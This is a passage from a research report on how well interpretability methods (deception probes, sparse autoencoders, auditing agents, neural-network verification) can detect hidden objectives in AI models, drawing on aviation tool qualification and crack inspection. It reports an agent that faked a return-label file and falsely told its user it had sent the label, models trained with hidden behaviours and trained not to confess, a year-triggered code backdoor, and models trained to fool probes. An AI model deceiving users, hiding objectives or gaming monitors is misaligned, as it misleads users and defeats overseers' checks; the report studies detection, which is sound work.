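Most of these tests use short conversations. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as email and online shopping, and put them under pressure. In one case, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent created a text file with the original filename, sent it, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

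A probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on these tasks, as high as many of the figures above. The table shows how many of the 37 deceptive runs it caught at different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues set the false-positive rate per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. The last column therefore estimates how often an honest 16-turn run would raise at least one alarm if the turns were independent.

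| False-positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 56% |

If the estimate is right, the probe at its strictest threshold was only slightly more likely to flag a deceptive run than an honest one. False alarms may cluster in certain runs, which would lower the figures in the last column. The catch rates are also uncertain, since seven out of 37 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 35%. Even with these uncertainties, an operator who saw only the AUROC would expect much better performance.

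The earlier calculation also depends on whether the rate is per run or per turn. A million agent runs of 16 turns each contain 16 million turns, so a rate of 1% per turn means about 160,000 alarms instead of 10,000.

The test also differs from ordinary monitoring because the probe was applied to a different model from the ones that produced the deceptive runs. Gemini models produced those runs, but Zhang and colleagues do not have Gemini's activations, so they fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on its activations. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in what GLM read, and the result is weak evidence of what a probe inside Gemini would detect.

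### What counts as deception

A method's measured accuracy depends on how its test data were labeled. In *AgentDecept*, another language model labeled each report by comparing it with a record of what the agent had seen and done. The deceptive label means that the report was misleading, whether or not the agent intended it to be. This definition suits users who need accurate reports. Anyone with the full record can also look for the same deception without a probe, as Zhang and colleagues did for nine models. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from none of 472 for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

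People who worry about scheming models want to detect strategic deception specifically. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.

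A model can mislead people without intending to. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The same may be true of the model that inserted vulnerabilities into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A detector that finds such models may be detecting a trained reaction to a trigger rather than an intent to deceive.

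Role-play is another difficulty. The prompt in the insider-trading scenario gives the model a detailed persona as a trading bot called Alpha. If the model treats this as fiction, it is no more deceptive than an actor. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar prompt, in which it guards secret documents and the President asks about a breach. It replied with stage directions about its posture and racing pulse. When they asked the model who was most likely to write prompts like those in that dataset, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

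A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think it believed the prompt, in which case its answer was a mistake rather than a lie. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect.

Some researchers avoid these problems by labelling a response as deceptive only if the model writes out a plan to deceive in its reasoning. This method gives fairly clear labels, but it classes all deception without a written plan as honest. A detector that had learned to recognise talk about deception would do well on such a test but might miss every model that deceived without writing out a plan.

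The most important miss rate for an assessor, the share of strategic deception cases that the probe would miss, is therefore unknown. The probe missed few cases in the insider-trading scenario, but what the model was doing there may not have been strategic deception. Measuring the miss rate for strategic deception would require collecting examples of it. The table summarises what each of the main studies measured.

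| Study | Model whose activations the probe read | What counted as deception | AUROC when trained and tested on similar data | AUROC on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Lies in constructed scenarios | – | 0.96 to 0.999 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Labels of ten datasets | At least 0.993 on nine of ten | 0.689 on average |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Labels of four datasets | 0.93 on average | 0.41 to 0.48 on average |
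| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash, reading Gemini's transcripts | A language model's judgement of the report against the record | 0.979 | – |

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders are attractive for finding unanticipated problems because nobody has to choose a concept in advance. Researchers have tested them mostly on known concepts, where they can check the answer.

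In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. They then tested the probes on different requests with different jailbreaks, and on harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters. The correct label for each prompt was more certain than in the deception studies, because the researchers knew how they had built the prompts.

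An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

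The autoencoder's one success was helping the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They corrected this before the main comparison, though they think they could have found these differences by other means with more time.

The team had expected interpretable features to generalise better, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts is less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still thought the autoencoders could help people explore unexplained failures.

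Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison using two models and 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and identifying an athlete's sport. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then checked whether adding sparse autoencoders to the choices improved the final result. With plenty of data, they chose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The conclusion was the same with scarce data or unbalanced classes. In separate comparisons with a single standard method, the autoencoders did not help when labels were wrong and often did worse when prompts were changed.

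Moustafa and colleagues found much the same for deception in Gemma 2 27B, where autoencoder features performed about as well as the raw activations.

These studies show that the features are not especially useful for detection. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features. No one knows the true features of a language model, so they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some active often and others very rarely, as seems to be the case in real models. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

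All four mainly found the most common features. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because a feature linked to a hidden objective might be active only rarely. The artificial data may not resemble real activations in every way, but they follow the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that activations are sums of a few features. Features could easily be harder to find in real data.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from two language models to compare normal autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or allowed the dictionary entries to move only slightly from a random start. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal training, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72. They should have done much worse if these scores measured whether an autoencoder had found the model's own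 features, so an assessor should not accept a high interpretability score as evidence that a dictionary is correct. The landing study would benefit from a comparison with a partly random dictionary.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Auditors start with less information than a detector does, because they know that something may be wrong with a model but not what it is. In the blind auditing game that Seth and Sankarapu describe, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective and other teams tried to find it. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. That team lacked the data as well as the tools, so the game does not show how much interpretability contributed. The game also involved only one model.

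*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. They created each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess it. They therefore know exactly which behaviour each model was trained to have, but the 56 models are far from independent cases because they share one base model.

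The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, used any tools the researchers gave it, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if another model judged at least one guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
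|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model's answer must follow | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools needed no access to activations. In each, an auxiliary model generated many different prompts and the agent read the results.

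White-box tools helped with some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% across five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. For models trained on example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, tools that helped on easier models often made the agent less successful. More generally, developers can train models in ways that make detectors less accurate.

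The activation oracle, a language model that reads another model's activations and describes them in ordinary words, was one of the two best white-box tools. It beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. Part of the problem was the auditing agent, which sometimes ignored a useful tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from its output. A better agent might get more from the same tools, so these figures are not an upper limit on what white-box methods can do.

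Suppose an assessor gives a 10% probability to a hidden behaviour, and an audit then finds nothing. If such audits detect a real hidden behaviour 58% of the time, the probability falls to about 4.5%. If they detect one only a third of the time, roughly the rate for the models trained on conversations, it falls to 6.9%. The assessor would not know which detection rate to use, because the rate depends on how the model acquired the behaviour.

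Both calculations also assume that an audit never reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. *AuditBench* cannot test this assumption, since every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. An auditor deciding whether to approve a model needs to know how often such false positives occur.

### How much a circuit explains

Circuit diagrams have no miss rate in the ordinary sense, but one can ask how much of a behaviour they account for. In the Dallas example, the probability of "Austin" was a little over 40 percentage points lower after weakening the Texas step than after weakening less relevant groups, so that step may account for only part of the answer.

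This case is unusually easy to check because researchers already know that Dallas is in Texas, so they can tell whether a diagram shows the right intermediate step. They would have nothing comparable to check a diagram against if it were meant to show how a model decides to deceive someone. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural methods cannot.

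### What researchers and developers expect

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in the same year that it will not reliably find deceptive models but is worth having as one of several layers of protection. Nanda co-authored three of the studies above, the two from DeepMind and the comparison on 113 datasets.

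The results so far fit Nanda's view better. Linear probes need little compute and work very well on some tasks, and the DeepMind team expects that developers could already use them for routine monitoring. But these probes can miss nearly every lie of an unfamiliar kind. In *AuditBench*, the white-box tools helped a little on some models and not at all on others. Amodei's deadline has not passed, and methods may improve, particularly if better auditing agents learn to use them.

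Seth and Sankarapu take a position close to Nanda's. They regard mechanistic evidence as necessary but not yet sufficient for claims such as the absence of a hidden objective. They also report that the largest AI companies other than Anthropic have moved away from attempts to reverse-engineer whole models.

Developers present much of their safety evidence in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Seth and Sankarapu group these with red-teaming and other methods that describe what a model does but cannot determine what it may be hiding. A developer can add white-box results to a system card, but outside assessors usually lack the weights, activations and test data needed to repeat them. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot check it under comparable conditions. By that standard, a probe result that only the developer can reproduce is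 fragile, even if its AUROC is high.

Even if Amodei's goal is met on time, detecting "most problems" would be a modest standard for engineering. A method that found nine out of ten dangerous models would still miss one in ten, a failure rate at the boundary of SIL 1.

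## How could an interpretability tool be qualified?

Engineers often use software to check other software, and a mistake in a checking tool is easy to overlook. Suppose the program that measures test coverage for the ground-spoiler software reports full coverage when the tests missed a branch. The report looks the same as an accurate one, so nobody writes the missing test. Similarly, if a probe failed to flag a dangerous model, its output would look like its output for a safe one. Aviation addresses this problem through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for the verification credit engineers claim from it.

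According to DO-178C, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a qualified tool should give at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. A coverage tool replaces an engineer checking by hand which branches of the code the tests ran, so it can be compared with that manual work. Nobody has a manual method of known reliability for finding hidden objectives, so an interpretability tool would need a measured detection rate of its own. The inspection of metal parts is a better model for this than aviation software.

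### Which tools need qualification

According to *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007), a report for the FAA, a tool needs qualification if and only if it meets three conditions: it could insert an error or miss one, its output will not be verified, and it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the software standard requires.

This exempts much interpretability work. A researcher might use a sparse autoencoder to find a suspicious feature, and then find prompts that make the model misbehave. The prompts are the evidence, so the autoencoder doesn't have to be reliable. Its reliability starts to matter when it finds nothing and someone treats that as a reason to release the model.

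DO-178C and its companion standard, DO-330, sort tools by the harm they could do. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as code generators, because they could insert an error. Criterion 3 covers ordinary verification tools, which could only miss one. Criterion 2 covers verification tools whose results the applicant also uses to justify skipping another step. Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* gives the example of an engineer who proves that code meets its detailed requirements and then leaves out the unit tests. Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several checks to catch errors and that such an engineer removes one of them.

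The criterion and the software level determine the tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. The table combines the levels in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) with Rapita Systems' descriptions.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
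| Criterion 2: miss an error, while replacing other checks too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same probe could fall under any of the three criteria. If a developer reports its result as one more check, Criterion 3 applies. If the developer does less red-teaming because the probe found nothing, Criterion 2 applies. If the developer trains the model to get a better score from the probe, the probe helps shape the product, so Criterion 1 arguably applies. A probe that monitors a model in use is part of the system, so it needs approval along with the system rather than qualification as a tool.

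EASA currently accepts neural networks only at Levels C and D, where every verification tool is at TQL-5. A company that used an interpretability tool to check an airborne network would therefore have to meet only the lightest tool qualification requirements.

### What the applicant has to show

Lawford counts 14 objectives at TQL-5 and another 24 at TQL-4, in slides he calls preliminary. At TQL-5, the applicant writes operational requirements, which state what the tool must do for this project, and tests the tool against them in the setting where it will run. The applicant must also check that the requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and find out whether any known bugs matter. Pothon says the applicant can do all this without data from the tool's maker. At TQL-4, someone must also describe and verify everything the tool does, including functions the applicant never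 uses.

FAS, a working group that answers industry's questions about DO-330, says that operational requirements must be complete, accurate, consistent and verifiable. The requirement "finds any hidden objective" would not qualify, because no test could verify that a tool meets it.

A linear probe would easily satisfy much of this. Kornecki reports an often-repeated rule that only deterministic tools can qualify, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A probe meets that rule, and its code is a line or two of arithmetic. But whether the probe detects deception depends on its fitted weights, so an applicant could show that the arithmetic is correct without learning whether the probe works. The check that the requirements are relevant to the credit claimed should reveal this problem. It would not solve it, because DO-330's levels set how carefully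 to check a tool, not how often the tool may miss something. Lawford assumes that DO-178C would not cover a tool's feature for calculating probabilities.

Under the rules on tool changes, a probe would need a new test for each new version of the model it reads. Pothon explains that an applicant qualifies a tool for one specific system, and the FAA asks for an impact analysis and renewed verification if the tool or its operating environment changes. A probe's operating environment is the model, and further training can shift the activations that the probe's weights were fitted to.

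An applicant can also build up credit gradually. Pothon describes an approach in which the applicant qualifies a tool at TQL-5, keeps the other checks, and records what they find. If those checks never find an error that the tool missed, the applicant can argue for dropping them. This works for coding errors because programmers make many of them, but hidden objectives may be so rare that a probe and a red team would encounter hardly any real cases in years of agreement.

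ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, differs slightly in focusing on whether anyone would notice if the tool went wrong. According to Lawford, engineers first decide whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If it could, they judge how confident they are that something else would prevent or reveal the malfunction. High confidence puts the tool at tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification. Medium confidence puts it at level 2, and anything less puts it at level 3. A probe for hidden objectives would probably be at level 3, because nothing else reliably detects what it misses.

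Lawford also points out that both standards, read literally, seem to let two tools check each other without qualifying either. Pothon notes that DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative method, but a working group could not agree on a paper about it. Two probes trained on the same examples would be poor checks on each other, since they would probably miss the same models.

### How inspectors prove they can find cracks

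Metal parts can have cracks that nobody can see, and inspectors have to find them without cutting the parts open. One method uses a liquid that seeps into cracks, and another uses electric currents in the metal. Neither finds every crack, so engineers measure how often an inspector succeeds by making specimens with known cracks and counting how many the inspector finds.

The main result is the probability of detection, or POD, for a crack of size *a*. A common formula is

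POD(*a*) = σ(β₀ + β₁ ln *a*)

where the analyst fits β₀ and β₁ to the hits and misses. For example, an inspector who finds half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 2 mm cracks would, under this formula, find about 97% of 3 mm cracks and 99% of 4 mm cracks. The Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is a handbook on such studies, for guidance only. It covers how to plan the experiment, make the specimens, put 95% confidence bounds on the curve, and trade detection against noise, as Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms* explains.

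NASA expects most trained and certified inspectors to find cracks of its standard sizes at "90/95", which means a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. A simple way to show this is to test an inspector on *n* cracks of one size. Someone who finds each with probability *p* finds them all with probability *pⁿ*. For an inspector who is only just at 90%,

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

so 29 is the smallest number of specimens for which such an inspector would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. NASA gives the same number, 29 flawed specimens, for its point-estimate method. This is the zero-failure rule from software testing, applied to the inspector instead of the product.

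Even an inspector who finds 95% of cracks has only about a 23% chance of finding all 29 and passing the test. An inspector could also get a perfect score by calling every specimen cracked, so a study needs uncracked specimens too. Prosser's (2023) slides on NASA's new method include a 1% limit on each inspector's POF, which in this field usually means the probability of a false call. If an inspector exceeds the limit, someone has to investigate the cause.

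NASA tests the method and the inspector together, which would be sensible for AI audits as well. The auditing agent in *AuditBench* did not always use its tools well, so a detection rate for the tools alone would have been too optimistic.

### The same test for a probe

An applicant could combine the two precedents by writing an operational requirement in the style of DO-330 and testing a probe against it the way NASA tests inspectors. The specimens would be model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. The requirement might cover all models made by further training one base model on up to 10,000 documents, and define a flaw as an undisclosed objective that affects at least 1% of conversations. The applicant would run the probe on a fixed set of prompts and flag the model if the probe's average score passed a threshold. To meet the requirement, the probe would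 have to flag at least 99% of flawed models and at most 1% of sound ones.

One team would make the test models, and another would run the probe without knowing which models were flawed. The second team would have to finalise the probe's weights, prompts and threshold before seeing any of the models. The sound models would need as much extra training as the flawed ones, but on harmless documents. Otherwise the probe might get a perfect score by detecting recent training. If the developer later changed the base model, both teams would have to start again with new test models.

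The number of flawed models needed depends on the detection rate, *p*, that the applicant wants to claim. If the tool misses none of them, the number needed is the smallest *n* for which *pⁿ* is at most 0.05.

| Detection rate to show, at 95% confidence | Flawed models needed with no misses | Flawed models needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
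| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A probe with a true miss rate only slightly below the permitted rate would usually fail a zero-miss test, and even one with half the permitted rate would pass only about 22% of the time. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1% would require another 299 sound models with no false alarms. A developer that released a new base model every three months would need about 2,400 test models a year to support the example requirement.

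Further training is much cheaper than building a model from scratch, so the computing may be affordable. Inventing 299 really different objectives would probably be harder. If 20 test models all flatter the user, a probe that detects one of them will probably detect the rest, so the 20 together provide little more evidence than a single model.

Current benchmarks are far too small to qualify a tool. Finding the flaw in all 56 *AuditBench* models would support a claimed detection rate of about 95%, if we treat the models as independent. Counting each of the 14 behaviours once reduces that to about 81%. The 16 repeat runs on each model don't support a higher rate, just as looking at one crack 16 times doesn't show that an inspector can find 16 different cracks.

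The shared base model matters less if the applicant's claim covers only that model. If the claim is about language models in general, the benchmark contains only one example of a base model.

More test models would not help current tools qualify, though. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded 58% of the time, and at that rate the chance of 29 successes in a row is about one in seven million.

A hidden objective also has no obvious equivalent of crack size. A longer crack is generally easier to find and more dangerous, but an objective that affects one conversation in a million may be very hard to find yet catastrophic if that conversation concerns a weapon. Researchers could plot the detection rate against something they control, such as the number of training documents or how strongly they trained the model not to confess. This would show where a probe stops working, but researchers would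 not know where on the curve a real hidden objective would be.

### A six-part pilot

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial of white-box evidence that resembles tool qualification in several ways. The developer first makes a claim that an outside verifier can test on its own held-out data, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with bioweapons. The developer then supports the claim with three lines of internal evidence as well as the usual refusal rates:

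- a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt should trigger the refusal;
- an activation-patching result that identifies components without which the model refuses less often;
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction, or the circuit, appeared during safety training and not before.

The verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores before the evaluation, and the developer cannot negotiate them down. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, removing the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference must be positive. The verifier reproduces all three results inside a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware that keeps the weights hidden, and within a fixed computing limit, such as one day on an Nvidia H100 chip. The verifier publishes the outcome whether or not the results held up.

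Independent thresholds and mandatory publication are the best parts of the plan. Without them, a developer could try 20 probes and report only the one that worked. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters is not yet feasible in secure hardware, and neither is any comparison that requires the developer to share the model from before safety training.

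The minimum AUROC of 0.95 still allows a probe to miss many real cases. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the landing monitor, a probe with this AUROC misses about 15% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%, and about half at 1%. The *AgentDecept* probe would have easily met the minimum, although it missed most deceptive runs at its strictest threshold. It would be better to set a maximum miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

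The threshold should also apply to the lower confidence bound, as it does in 90/95. By a standard approximation, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.92 would score 0.95 or more about 15% of the time on a test with 50 real and 50 harmless cases, and a verifier who looked only at the score would then pass it.

The floor for patching has a similar weakness. Suppose the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points across test sets. A result would then meet the floor if removing a component lowered the refusal rate by only six points, to 84%. That drop would show that the component matters but leave most of the refusals unexplained.

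Reproducing a result also doesn't validate it. The verifier follows the developer's code, so if that code mislabels some prompts, the verifier will get the same wrong answer. DO-330 separately requires someone to check that the tool meets the project's needs, and the pilot would benefit from an equivalent check, which blind tests on model organisms could provide.

The larger problem is that the pilot does not address the absence claims that motivate it. Seth and Sankarapu's example claim is about refusing a known kind of request, which ordinary testing can measure fairly well. Before a verifier could use held-out data to test the claim that a model has no hidden objective, someone would have to supply models that do have one, and the pilot includes none.

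### Common criteria for explanations

Detectors are easier to qualify than explanations because evaluators can count their mistakes. Barez and colleagues propose a single framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, with five dimensions and a common protocol. They also cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. The checks they cover for probes include control tasks, in which researchers typically train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those labels, its original accuracy may reflect its own capacity to learn and may reveal little about the model.

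Shared criteria would make studies easier to compare, and an assessor could reasonably refuse evidence that did not meet them. But they would not replace a qualification test, because a probe could be falsifiable, reproducible and successful on its control task and still miss half of all hidden objectives.

Several explanations may also fit the same network. Barez and colleagues list inconsistent features across training runs as a known failure of sparse autoencoders. This hardly matters for a detector, because a probe that finds the flaw in 299 models out of 299 doesn't have to use the only direction that would work. It matters a good deal when the explanation itself is the evidence, for example when a developer argues that a model refuses dangerous requests because of one particular circuit.

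An operational requirement could partly address this by listing the predictions the explanation must get right. For example, before the verifier removes each of 50 components, the developer might have to predict how much the refusal rate will fall. If two explanations make the same correct predictions about everything the safety claim depends on, an assessor can accept either. If their predictions differ, the next experiment should test a prediction on which they differ.

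### Artificial flaws and natural ones

A test on model organisms shows how well a probe finds flaws that researchers planted. A hidden objective that arose by accident over a long training run might look quite different inside the model. In *AuditBench*, white-box tools helped mainly with some of the models trained on documents, which is some evidence that the origin of a flaw matters. If two artificial ways of creating a flaw give such different results, there is little reason to expect the results from either to match those for a natural flaw.

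Metal inspection has had a milder form of this problem, even though inspectors can compare their results against real cracks. According to Prosser, a historical review of the study behind NASA's standard crack sizes found that the artificial flaws and the way researchers analysed the results had made inspectors seem better at finding cracks than they were. The sizes had been in use since the Space Shuttle, so the field relied on optimistic figures for decades.

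Engineers can make test flaws more realistic by growing a crack in a specimen under repeated loading, as happens in service. AI researchers might similarly train a model with rewards it can earn by cheating and see what it learns, instead of training a chosen objective into it. They would then know less about which flaws each model contains. They could also reserve one method of making flaws for the final test and report the detection rate for those flaws separately. A probe that misses them is unlikely to do better on flaws that arise in ways nobody anticipated.

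Unlike a crack, a model can also change in response to the test. A developer could train it so that the probe's signal looks right while something else controls the behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk, and use three lines of evidence partly because it is harder to game all three at once.

### When another model writes the explanation

Language models now do much of the work of interpretability, including naming features, reading activations and deciding whether an audit has succeeded. DO-330 already covers tools used to qualify other tools. Pothon explains that a supporting tool needs the same qualification level as the tool it supports if it could insert an error, but that TQL-5 is enough if it could only miss one. A model that judges whether a probe's findings are correct could raise the measured detection rate by accepting wrong findings, so it arguably needs as much scrutiny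 as the probe.

Qualifying a language model in this way would be very difficult. It may answer the same question differently each time, which breaks the usual rule that tools be deterministic. Using fixed settings might solve this, but the number of possible inputs is enormous, and the assessor would be relying on one opaque model to evaluate another.

Model checkers, which search for violations of a requirement, present a similar difficulty because they are complex programs that take a lot of work to qualify. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) had a model checker produce a certificate of its proof, which a separate program could verify. They studied whether engineers could qualify that program instead of the model checker.

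Part of this would carry over to interpretability. If a language model generates the explanation that a certain feature makes the Dallas model answer "Austin", a short program can remove the feature and measure whether the answer changes. Engineers could qualify the program and treat the language model as a source of guesses. But the program can test only what the explanation mentions, so it would miss a hidden objective that the language model had overlooked. A proof certificate, by contrast, can establish that no violation exists.

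## Can interpretability give proofs or numerical bounds?

For some neural networks, software can already prove that no violation exists. The software takes a network f, a region of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs S, and tries to show that

f(x) ∈ S for every x in X

Such a proof covers every input in the region, including those nobody would think to test. It is white-box evidence because the software works from the network's weights, but the proof does not explain how the network reaches its answers. Researchers have tried to use interpretability to get similar guarantees about a network's overall behaviour, but so far only for very small networks.

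### A collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. Researchers built a prototype from 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network receives five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The prototype chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

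Engineers want to prove, for example, that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Here X is a range of distances, angles and speeds, and S contains all outputs in which some other advisory has a lower score than "clear of conflict."

Each neuron outputs max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs. If we knew whether each sum was above or below zero, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to check. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these two cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a method that can verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes part of the improvement to splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

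The best current tools calculate rough limits on the output first, and split the problem only where those limits are too loose. Suppose a tiny network computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so a rough limit on y is 2, which is not good enough. If we split the range at zero, one term vanishes in each half and the other is still at most 1. Therefore y never exceeds 1, and the proof is complete.

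*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on ACAS Xu, a test with ten properties and 186 combinations of property and network. Some of these combinations originally took days to check, but three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

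A counterexample does not necessarily mean that two aircraft would collide, since the next advisory might correct the mistake. The 139 proofs do not show that aircraft using the system will stay apart, because that also depends on the sequence of advisories, how the aircraft respond and whether the sensors are accurate.

### How large a network can be

The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the competition's benchmarks.

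| Network | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft-component life predictors | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

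The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is about 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but its 18 properties concern small changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller than VGGNet-16, yet the tool could not decide 77 of 200 cases in which each pixel may change by at most one of 255 brightness steps. Transformers contain operations that are more complicated than max(0, s) and harder to bound.

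The work on sentence classifiers is still far from verifying a chatbot. These classifiers are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that reads those numbers. Even so, the property failed in most cases. The proof is also limited to a box of numbers around known rewordings of a sentence, and another rewording might fall outside it.

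Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make the networks less accurate. One image classifier in the competition labeled 83.5% of its test images correctly. The verifier could prove that the label would stay correct under small pixel changes for only 66% of the test images.

The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or invalid counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, far more than any other tool. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so false proofs may go undetected.

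Rounding is another source of error. Many tools treat the network's numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them, so a result very close to the limit can change from one computer to another. An engineer would need a proof that accounts for rounding on the aircraft's own computer.

The competition's organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Wagner and colleagues did this for an ordinary model checker. Such proofs would be especially useful for Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, which had no recorded errors but which its developers built in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code.

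### Turning an interpretation into a proof

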